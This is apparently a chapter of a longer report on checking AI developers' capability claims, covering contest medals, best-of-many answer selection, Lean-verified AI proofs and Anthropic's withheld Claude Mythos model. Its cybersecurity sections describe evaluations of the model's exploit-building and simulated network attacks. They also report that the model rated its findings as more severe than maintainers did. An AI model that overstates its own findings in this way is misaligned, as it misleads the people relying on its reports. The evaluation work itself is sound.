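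When the benchmark's owner runs the test, a developer can't invent a result or quietly change the rules. Luck still affects the score, because ARC Prize uses a single run rather than averaging several. On 100 puzzles, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. ARC Prize also limits spending to $10,000 per run, but all 12 hidden-game runs it lists for GPT-6 Astra cost more, so readers can't assume that every model gets the same budget.

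Benchmark owners also need money, and ARC Prize's donors include AI laboratories. ARC Prize names these donors publicly, gives them no access to hidden questions, and has outside academics review its methods, though not each result. FrontierMath had weaker protections in 2024, when some of the people writing its questions didn't know who was funding it.

ARC Prize also limits how long a developer can withhold a bad score. When it tests a model before release, it publishes the results within 30 days of the model's public release, whatever its sponsors want. There is no deadline if the developer never releases the model.

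## Competition medals and solved mathematics problems

Contest organisers write new problems each year, so a developer can't have trained its model on the questions. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth 7 points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said a general-purpose model had scored 35 out of 42 under the same time limits. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. This was a large advance on 2024, when DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with specialised systems. People had to translate the questions into a formal language for those systems, which then needed up to three days for some problems.

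The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its own, according to The Decoder. The threshold for gold was 35, so losing one point would have meant silver. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's team, argued that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking guidelines. His objection was reasonable, but OpenAI published its proofs and nobody appears to have found a serious mistake, so its score was probably right.

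OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony in Australia, and Google followed two days later. The organisers had asked the AI companies they were working with to wait, by most accounts for a week after the ceremony, so that the students would get the attention first. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the one organiser the company spoke to had asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it did. Hassabis said that Google had respected the board's request and announced once it had permission. Both accounts may be true, because OpenAI hadn't joined the official marking and may never have received the longer request. Still, OpenAI got two days of headlines partly because it didn't wait for the organisers to mark its work. Developers have little reason to wait for official marking if the public treats medals awarded without it the same way.

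### Programming contests

| Contest in 2025 | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division, July | OpenAI second | First, with a score about 9.5% higher |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, August | OpenAI's score would have placed sixth | First |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, September | OpenAI 12 of 12 problems, Google DeepMind 10 | 11 of 12 |

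At the AtCoder final in Tokyo, contestants had ten hours to write a program for an optimisation problem that has no known perfect answer. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, beat OpenAI's model, which finished ahead of every other human finalist. The organisers had advertised the event as a contest between humans and AI and streamed it live, so OpenAI could not have kept a bad result quiet, as it could have at the IMO.

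According to Lean, the organisation behind a language for computer-checked proofs, the formal theorem prover AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems during the December 2025 Putnam, a hard American mathematics contest for undergraduates.

### What contests control

A contest fixes the problems, the time limit and usually the marking, but not how much computing power a developer uses. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model for four and a half hours gets 4,500 hours of work, which would take one copy about six months. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisers could judge whether proofs were correct, but could not confirm how much computing power a company had used or whether people had helped.

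Developers may also generate many answers and choose which to submit. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in 10 of 100 tries, and a second model checks the proofs. If the checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, it will accept about 9 of each, so a random pick from the accepted proofs will be right half the time. If it accepts only 1% of wrong proofs, the pick will be right 91% of the time. A better checker can therefore raise the contest score from 50% to 91% without any improvement in the model that writes the proofs. At the ICPC, OpenAI used several models to write programs, and one of those models chose which to submit. The contest's judges also report whether a submission is correct, and OpenAI needed nine submissions for the hardest problem.

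Elicitation made a large difference on the 2025 IMO problems. The testing project MathArena gave Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro model 32 tries per problem, had it select the best answer, and awarded it only 13 points. Two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, then got the same model to solve five of the six problems by having it repeatedly check and correct its own work. A medal therefore reflects the method as well as the model, and doesn't measure what a user can get from a single question. The version Google released to customers in August 2025 was also different from the one that won gold. It was faster, but reached only bronze standard in the company's own tests.

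First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, has tested AI on research problems with no published solutions. In the first round, in February 2026, developers ran their own systems. Anthropic (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI claimed six correct solutions out of ten. OpenAI later accepted that one of the six was wrong, and disclosed that some of its answers were "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment".

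The October round was much stricter. Five systems had 24 hours each and no human input, 30 experts marked anonymised answers, and wrong answers lost points. First Proof published the costs and logs as well as the scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved 9 for $1,888, which is more than $900 for each additional solution. Someone who knew only the higher score would badly misjudge what a small budget could buy. All ten problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, so the results don't show how the systems would do on a problem that needs hundreds of pages.

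### Claims about open problems

Contest problems already have answers, so solving them adds nothing to mathematics. A developer that claims to have solved an open problem has to show that its proof is new as well as correct. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post, according to eWeek's 2026 article *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

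Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it takes a different ability from solving the problems. Checking the proofs by computer would not have exposed the mistake, because it confirms only that a proof is correct. Judging whether a result is new requires knowledge of the literature.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when it announced progress on Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, but an internal OpenAI model found arrangements in which it grows faster by a fixed power of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Tech Jack Solutions says Bloom was one of the checkers and notes that the exact growth rate is still unknown. OpenAI said in the announcement that it had tried the model on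 "a collection of Erdős problems", so the number of attempts matters here too.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. Two weeks later, on 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The announcement came before the papers, so outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's word until 6 October. A false claim would have been foolish, though, because mathematicians would soon have asked for the proofs.

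OpenAI then posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, some reporting full solutions and others partial progress. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A mathematician with a similar open problem could reasonably use 9% as a first estimate of the model's chance of making progress. The chance of a full solution would be lower, and the estimate might not apply to other kinds of problems, since OpenAI chose the 4,000.

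Counting failed attempts also raises the apparent amount of computing needed for each success. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, cites OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If the failed attempts took just as long, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress.

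OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. That error rate is very low, but it is a minimum, since nobody could have read all the papers carefully in a day.

None of the three withdrawn papers had code for Lean, the proof-checking language, but about 45% of the full set did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, warns that a result with Lean code has not necessarily been checked. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI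 never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that any theorem with Lean code was proved would be trusting the code too much for about one theorem in eight.

Some mathematicians objected to the whole exercise. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the results. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) replies that the group's initial statement began by telling companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. If so, OpenAI took the group's advice on how to publish but not on whether to do the work, and its mention of the group doesn't imply that the group endorsed the work.

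### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel does this, applying the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Mathematicians therefore don't have to trust the AI or read its code line by line, but they still have to check that the theorem's statement means what the developer claims.

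Buzzard lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially when an AI wrote it. The first is whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one. His example is a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement, though it has no valid proof.

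Somebody then has to compile the code, which can be difficult. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The remaining questions are whether the code proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Lean has had such a bug, but running several separately written checkers makes the risk much smaller, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. A published proof that passes all four tests is close to impossible to fake.

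### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that the points at which a particular function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, it would sharply limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, with 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher claims to have proven Riemann hypothesis using Claude* that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

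The note alone would have been weak evidence, even from a respected number theorist, but the code settled the matter within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof on 21 November, after volunteers worked through Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved reliable. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

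The statement was unusually easy to trust because it is only a few lines long. Specialists had added it to Mathlib and examined it before Alpöge released anything, so neither he nor Anthropic could have quietly substituted an easier theorem.

Torres (2026) writes in *No. 035* that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a conventional proof of the hypothesis, and that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Without a formal version, supporters and critics of such a proof may have to argue over individual steps for months.

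The length of Alpöge's code is poor evidence of the problem's difficulty. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the number of code lines per written page stayed the same, the shorter version would run to about 1,100 pages, which specialists could realistically read.

It is harder to say how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. Torres summarises a report in Quanta Magazine that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. Claude did work that no person could have done alone in that time, since someone writing 1,000 lines of Lean a day would need more than 46 years to write 17 million, but writing the lines may have been the easier part. Other mathematicians might get nearly as much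 from the same model if Alpöge mostly told it to keep going, but much less if he supplied the decisive ideas.

Lean checks only the finished code, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Full records of the conversations would help, as would giving the same model to several other experts with comparable problems. For now, the proof is excellent evidence of what Alpöge and Claude could do together, but weaker evidence of what Claude could do with a single prompt. OpenAI's 372 results are individually less spectacular but better evidence of what a model can do without an expert guiding it.

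Anthropic didn't present the announcement as a launch. Its shares had begun trading the day before, and Deutscher found no official statement from the company on the day of the announcement. Anthropic still had some influence over the release. Alpöge wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with the company's leadership.

### Yang–Mills and the choice of theorem

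Physicists use Yang–Mills theories to describe the forces between elementary particles, but nobody had proved that a quantum version exists in a mathematically exact sense. OpenAI announced such a proof in late October 2026. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) notes that this answered only half of the Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

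OpenAI initially withheld the proof from publication and approached outside experts to examine it, explain it and decide how to release it. The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the Yang–Mills group of five physicists. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were still checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The 1,147-page written proof would have to wait longer, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) reports that the group put the Lean proof online on 10 November with some material still missing.

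In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, a problem Lean could not have caught. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it was based on. On the same day, after criticism of the delay, they released everything else they had received from OpenAI and marked it as unassessed.

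OpenAI's result held up, but the episode shows how a developer could mislead people with a valid formal proof by proving a slightly weaker theorem and describing it as the famous one. This was impossible for the Riemann hypothesis because others had already written the formal statement. For Yang–Mills, OpenAI wrote both the statement and the proof, and only experts could see a gap between that statement and the original problem.

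Although OpenAI had approached these physicists, they published criticisms that the company would presumably have preferred to avoid, which is good evidence of their independence. Outsiders still had to rely on the physicists' word until 10 November because they weren't allowed to run the formal proof themselves.

### What a correct proof leaves out

Around the start of August 2026, before the larger release, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the text that the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026) took the $2,000 as the price of each solution, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. Brown acknowledged that there had been failures,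 but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company didn't disclose how many. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems at $200 each and solved only these ten, the cost per solution would have been $2,000, the same as Willison's figure.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans prepared the manuscripts with the same model that had solved the problems, and that the model then wrote the formal proofs. The papers are therefore poor evidence of how well the model can write a paper by itself, though the mathematics is no less impressive.

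The proofs also didn't show how far OpenAI was ahead of its rivals. eWeek reports Alpöge's claim that Claude Fable, an already public model, reproduced about half the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. If he is right, OpenAI's lead was smaller than the announcement suggested. But Alpöge worked from a list of problems that OpenAI had already shown an AI could solve, so Claude would probably have solved a much smaller share of the problems OpenAI originally tried.

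Experts can sometimes learn more by comparing a proof with their own experience. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that extended his 2016 theorem. He presumed it was correct because there was a Lean version, but he found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". He had given GPT-5.5 the same problem a month earlier, and it hadn't got very far. That failure was better evidence of the new model's progress than the formal proof, which would have been just as valid if an older model had found it.

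A correct proof is also weak evidence of how well a model performs on tasks that have no reliable checker. Lean can identify the one valid proof among 100 attempts, but no comparable tool can identify the one good business plan. Even a correct mathematical argument may make a poor paper. In First Proof's October round, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems, but reviewers found adequate citations in only 4 of its 10 answers.

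## Announcing a model while withholding it

Outsiders can check at least part of a developer's claim when it publishes a proof, but very little when it announces a powerful model and refuses to release it. The refusal still promotes the company, because customers and investors hear that it has built something too dangerous to sell, and nobody can try the model and find it less capable than they expected.

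A developer loses sales by withholding a model, but this loss is a poor signal of the model's strength because it is larger for a strong model than for a mediocre one. A diploma works as a signal in Spence's model because capable applicants give up less to earn it. Suppose a strong AI model would earn $100 million, a mediocre one would earn $10 million, and calling either too dangerous to release would bring publicity worth $30 million. A developer that cares only about money would release the strong model and withhold the mediocre one. An audience therefore needs some other reason to believe the claim, such as evidence it can check or a developer with a lot to lose if people later discover a bluff.

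Frightening stories also spread easily. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published in the model's system card, a document about its training, failures and safety. OpenAI left out the prompts and human help behind the episode, and writers such as Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story. The article suggests that companies make their products sound scarier than they are because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

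### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. OpenAI withheld the full version, citing possible misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that some AI researchers thought this a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

In May, OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions over several months. Its policy director, Jack Clark, presented this to the US Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. By the time the full model came out in November, the feared harms had not appeared and people could already use alternatives. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

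The lack of visible harm doesn't prove that OpenAI made up the danger, because the company had acted on a forecast and machine-written fake news is hard to detect and count. But OpenAI had offered little evidence of danger beyond the quality of the text, so sceptics had good reason to treat the next such warning as publicity.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much stronger evidence when it withheld a model seven years later. Fortune had already reported the model's existence in March 2026 after a data leak, so Anthropic couldn't have kept it secret. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

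Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

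Anthropic's main technical evidence concerned its models' ability to exploit software flaws, which means working out how to use them in an attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the company's researchers gave its models flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

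The researchers were unusually open about how many attempts their best-known discovery took. It was a 27-year-old bug that let attackers crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. They ran the model on OpenBSD's code about 1,000 times, for less than $20,000 in total, and also found several dozen other problems. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

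Readers had to take most of the other discoveries on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims "difficult to verify" and published cryptographic hashes of several reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and even a slight change to the document produces a different string. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had already written that exact text in April. A match would show that the company didn't invent the discovery afterwards, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

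On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), Anthropic blocks Fable's answers in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology, and the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Only vetted partners got the other new model, Mythos 5.

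### What critics and Anthropic said

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, saw a familiar routine, which he calls "Scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He notes that several people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had moved to Anthropic. He complains that the company just "tacked some guardrails on" before selling the model. But those guardrails target the skill that had caused the alarm, so how well they work matters a great deal.

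Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, comparing it to someone who has built a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the $100 million was the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. OpenAI was also a direct competitor and had itself withheld GPT-2.

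According to *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (Small, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Small treats this as a charge of using safety warnings for marketing, but the term usually means bending regulation to suit a company. A warning could help Anthropic get favourable rules even if it put customers off.

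Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the announcement "a marketing post". She objected that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with existing security tools or said how often it reported flaws that weren't real. Without that false-positive rate, readers can't tell how many of the claimed "thousands of vulnerabilities" are real. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar complaint about later results. He calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and objects that the company asks people to trust data it won't release in detail.

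Anthropic says it restricted the model's release because attackers could have used it before defenders were ready. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons for the restriction. Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution was justified this time.

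### What outsiders found

Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims about their own models. Outsiders tested Mythos, so someone who discounts these claims still has some evidence about it.

The British government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview tasks that required breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

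Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended organisation, though the model could clearly attack some poorly defended ones.

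Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (uncertainty range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equally capable, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

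It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic's credits had also paid for a great deal of extra searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that some small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is only partial evidence against a large advantage for Mythos, because recognising a flaw in preselected code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

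Mythos did poorly on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Many people and AI tools had already searched curl for bugs, so it was probably one of the hardest places to find anything new, and the result is little evidence of how Mythos would do on ordinary software.

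Epoch concluded that Mythos was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws might mostly be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Anthropic's warning was therefore better supported than its suggestion that Mythos was a large advance in both.

### How many flaws were real, and how many got fixed

The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly answered Khlaaf. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% real, but only 62.4% both real and high or critical. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings were real.

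That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't think it worth fixing. The rate also doesn't cover the 3,225 findings, out of 5,087 in total, that the company sent to maintainers without an outside review. By November, Stenberg had assessed 34 of 45 reports that Anthropic sent to curl. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

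Mythos also seems to have overstated the severity of its findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later found that among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The samples and judges differed, but a reader who relied on the April figure would have expected maintainers to rate many more of the flaws as serious.

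Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. The company's November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), points out that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. According to Poireault, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

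The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference:

| Calculation | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| 217 fixed, out of 37,966 findings of any kind | 0.6% |
| 217 fixed, out of 5,083 fixed or reported | 4% |
| 629 fixed, out of 5,087 reported | 12% |

The first figure is misleading as a measure of Mythos, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Even 12% is low, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. An unfixed flaw may still be real, so a low share is better evidence of a shortage of people to fix software than of false claims. But because defenders gain nothing from a flaw until it is fixed, the low share does count against the project's success.

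VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities it could attribute to Anthropic, which it takes as evidence against the danger. But the same result could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers didn't have the model, so it does little to show whether the alarm was false or the precaution worked.

### Did the head start help?

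Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. A head start for selected defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute or the developer releases the model.

In Commey's baseline case, attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute. If general release comes after nine weeks, the time between the Mythos announcement and Fable 5, and each delay follows the simple random pattern Commey assumes, a defender who needs two weeks on average has a 96% chance of finishing in time. A defender who needs three months has slightly less than an even chance. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported, so many defenders were probably closer to three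 months.

If Fable 5 had come with Mythos's full hacking ability, nine weeks would therefore have been too short for many of them. Blocking that ability gave defenders more time, as long as attackers couldn't get around the safeguards.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, Mythos. Nobody outside the company can say how much that cost, because it depends on how many customers would have paid for the model and whether Anthropic had the computing power to serve them. Partners who used up their credits were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Opus 4.8. The high price may mean the model was expensive to run, in which case limiting its release would have cost Anthropic less.

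The $100 million in credits also cost Anthropic less than it seems. The figure is a ceiling, and it is presumably based on the price customers would pay rather than the cost of running the model. The credits were partly a free trial for dozens of large organisations that could become customers. Marcus mentions that Anthropic's valuation rose after the announcement, but it might have risen as much if the company had sold the model instead.

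### Telling the motives apart

Some observations would be more likely if a developer mainly wanted publicity, and others if it mainly wanted to prevent harm.

| What to look for | If publicity is the main motive | If safety is the main motive | What happened with Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | The developer avoids it | The developer allows it | A British government institute tested the model and published its limits |
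| Bad results | The developer hides them | The developer reports them | Anthropic listed duplicates and withdrawn findings |
| Changes before release | Few | The dangerous skill becomes harder to use | Anthropic restricted Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity |
| Release date | It suits sales or fundraising | It follows progress on safeguards | Fable 5 came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a share offering |
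| Dangerous models that nobody has heard of | The developer sees no reason to withhold them | The developer withholds them quietly | Outsiders can't tell |

Outside testing is less decisive than the table suggests, because a developer with a strong model would welcome testing even if the developer only wanted attention. Willingness to publish bad results is somewhat better evidence of other motives. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates, a correction that did not help its publicity.

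The critics' best evidence is the release date. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 only 18 days later. It may have been close to finishing the safeguards, since it had also said it hoped to release such a model in the near future. Results of the same safeguard tests from before and after those 18 days would help settle the matter, as would internal records of why the company chose the date.

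Concern about harm and the desire for publicity could both be necessary to explain the decision to withhold. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against the share of any harm that it takes into account. Suppose a general release would bring a profit of 100 and do 80 of harm, while a restricted release would bring 60 and do 20 of harm. A laboratory that counts half the harm values the general release at 60 and the restricted one at 50, so it chooses the general release. If restricting the release also brings publicity worth 20, that option is worth 70, and the laboratory chooses it instead. But a laboratory that cared only about money would still choose the general release, which it would value at 100, over the restricted one, which it would value at 80.

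The outside tests make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger. They can't show how much the company also valued the attention, and people inside it may disagree about that.

### The lattice-cryptography results

Anthropic gave outsiders much better evidence on 30 November 2026, when it published four papers about lattice cryptography, along with computer-checked proofs in Lean. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points and is meant to resist quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

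The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Without that finding, a reader could easily think Claude had broken the encryption meant to protect the internet from quantum computers. The US standards agency soon said it remained confident in both standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers.

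Lean could confirm the proofs, but people had to judge what the proofs meant for encryption in use. Mythos launched without that combination of evidence. Anthropic showed a few patched flaws and asked readers to trust its claims about thousands more.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Mythos team, because attackers can use a report of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic could publish the lattice attack with less risk because the attack didn't break the standards. If it had, the company would have faced the same conflict between proving its claim and preventing harm. It could still have offered some proof without publishing the method, for example by letting the cryptographers choose encrypted messages for the model to decrypt.

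## What investors conclude from demonstrations

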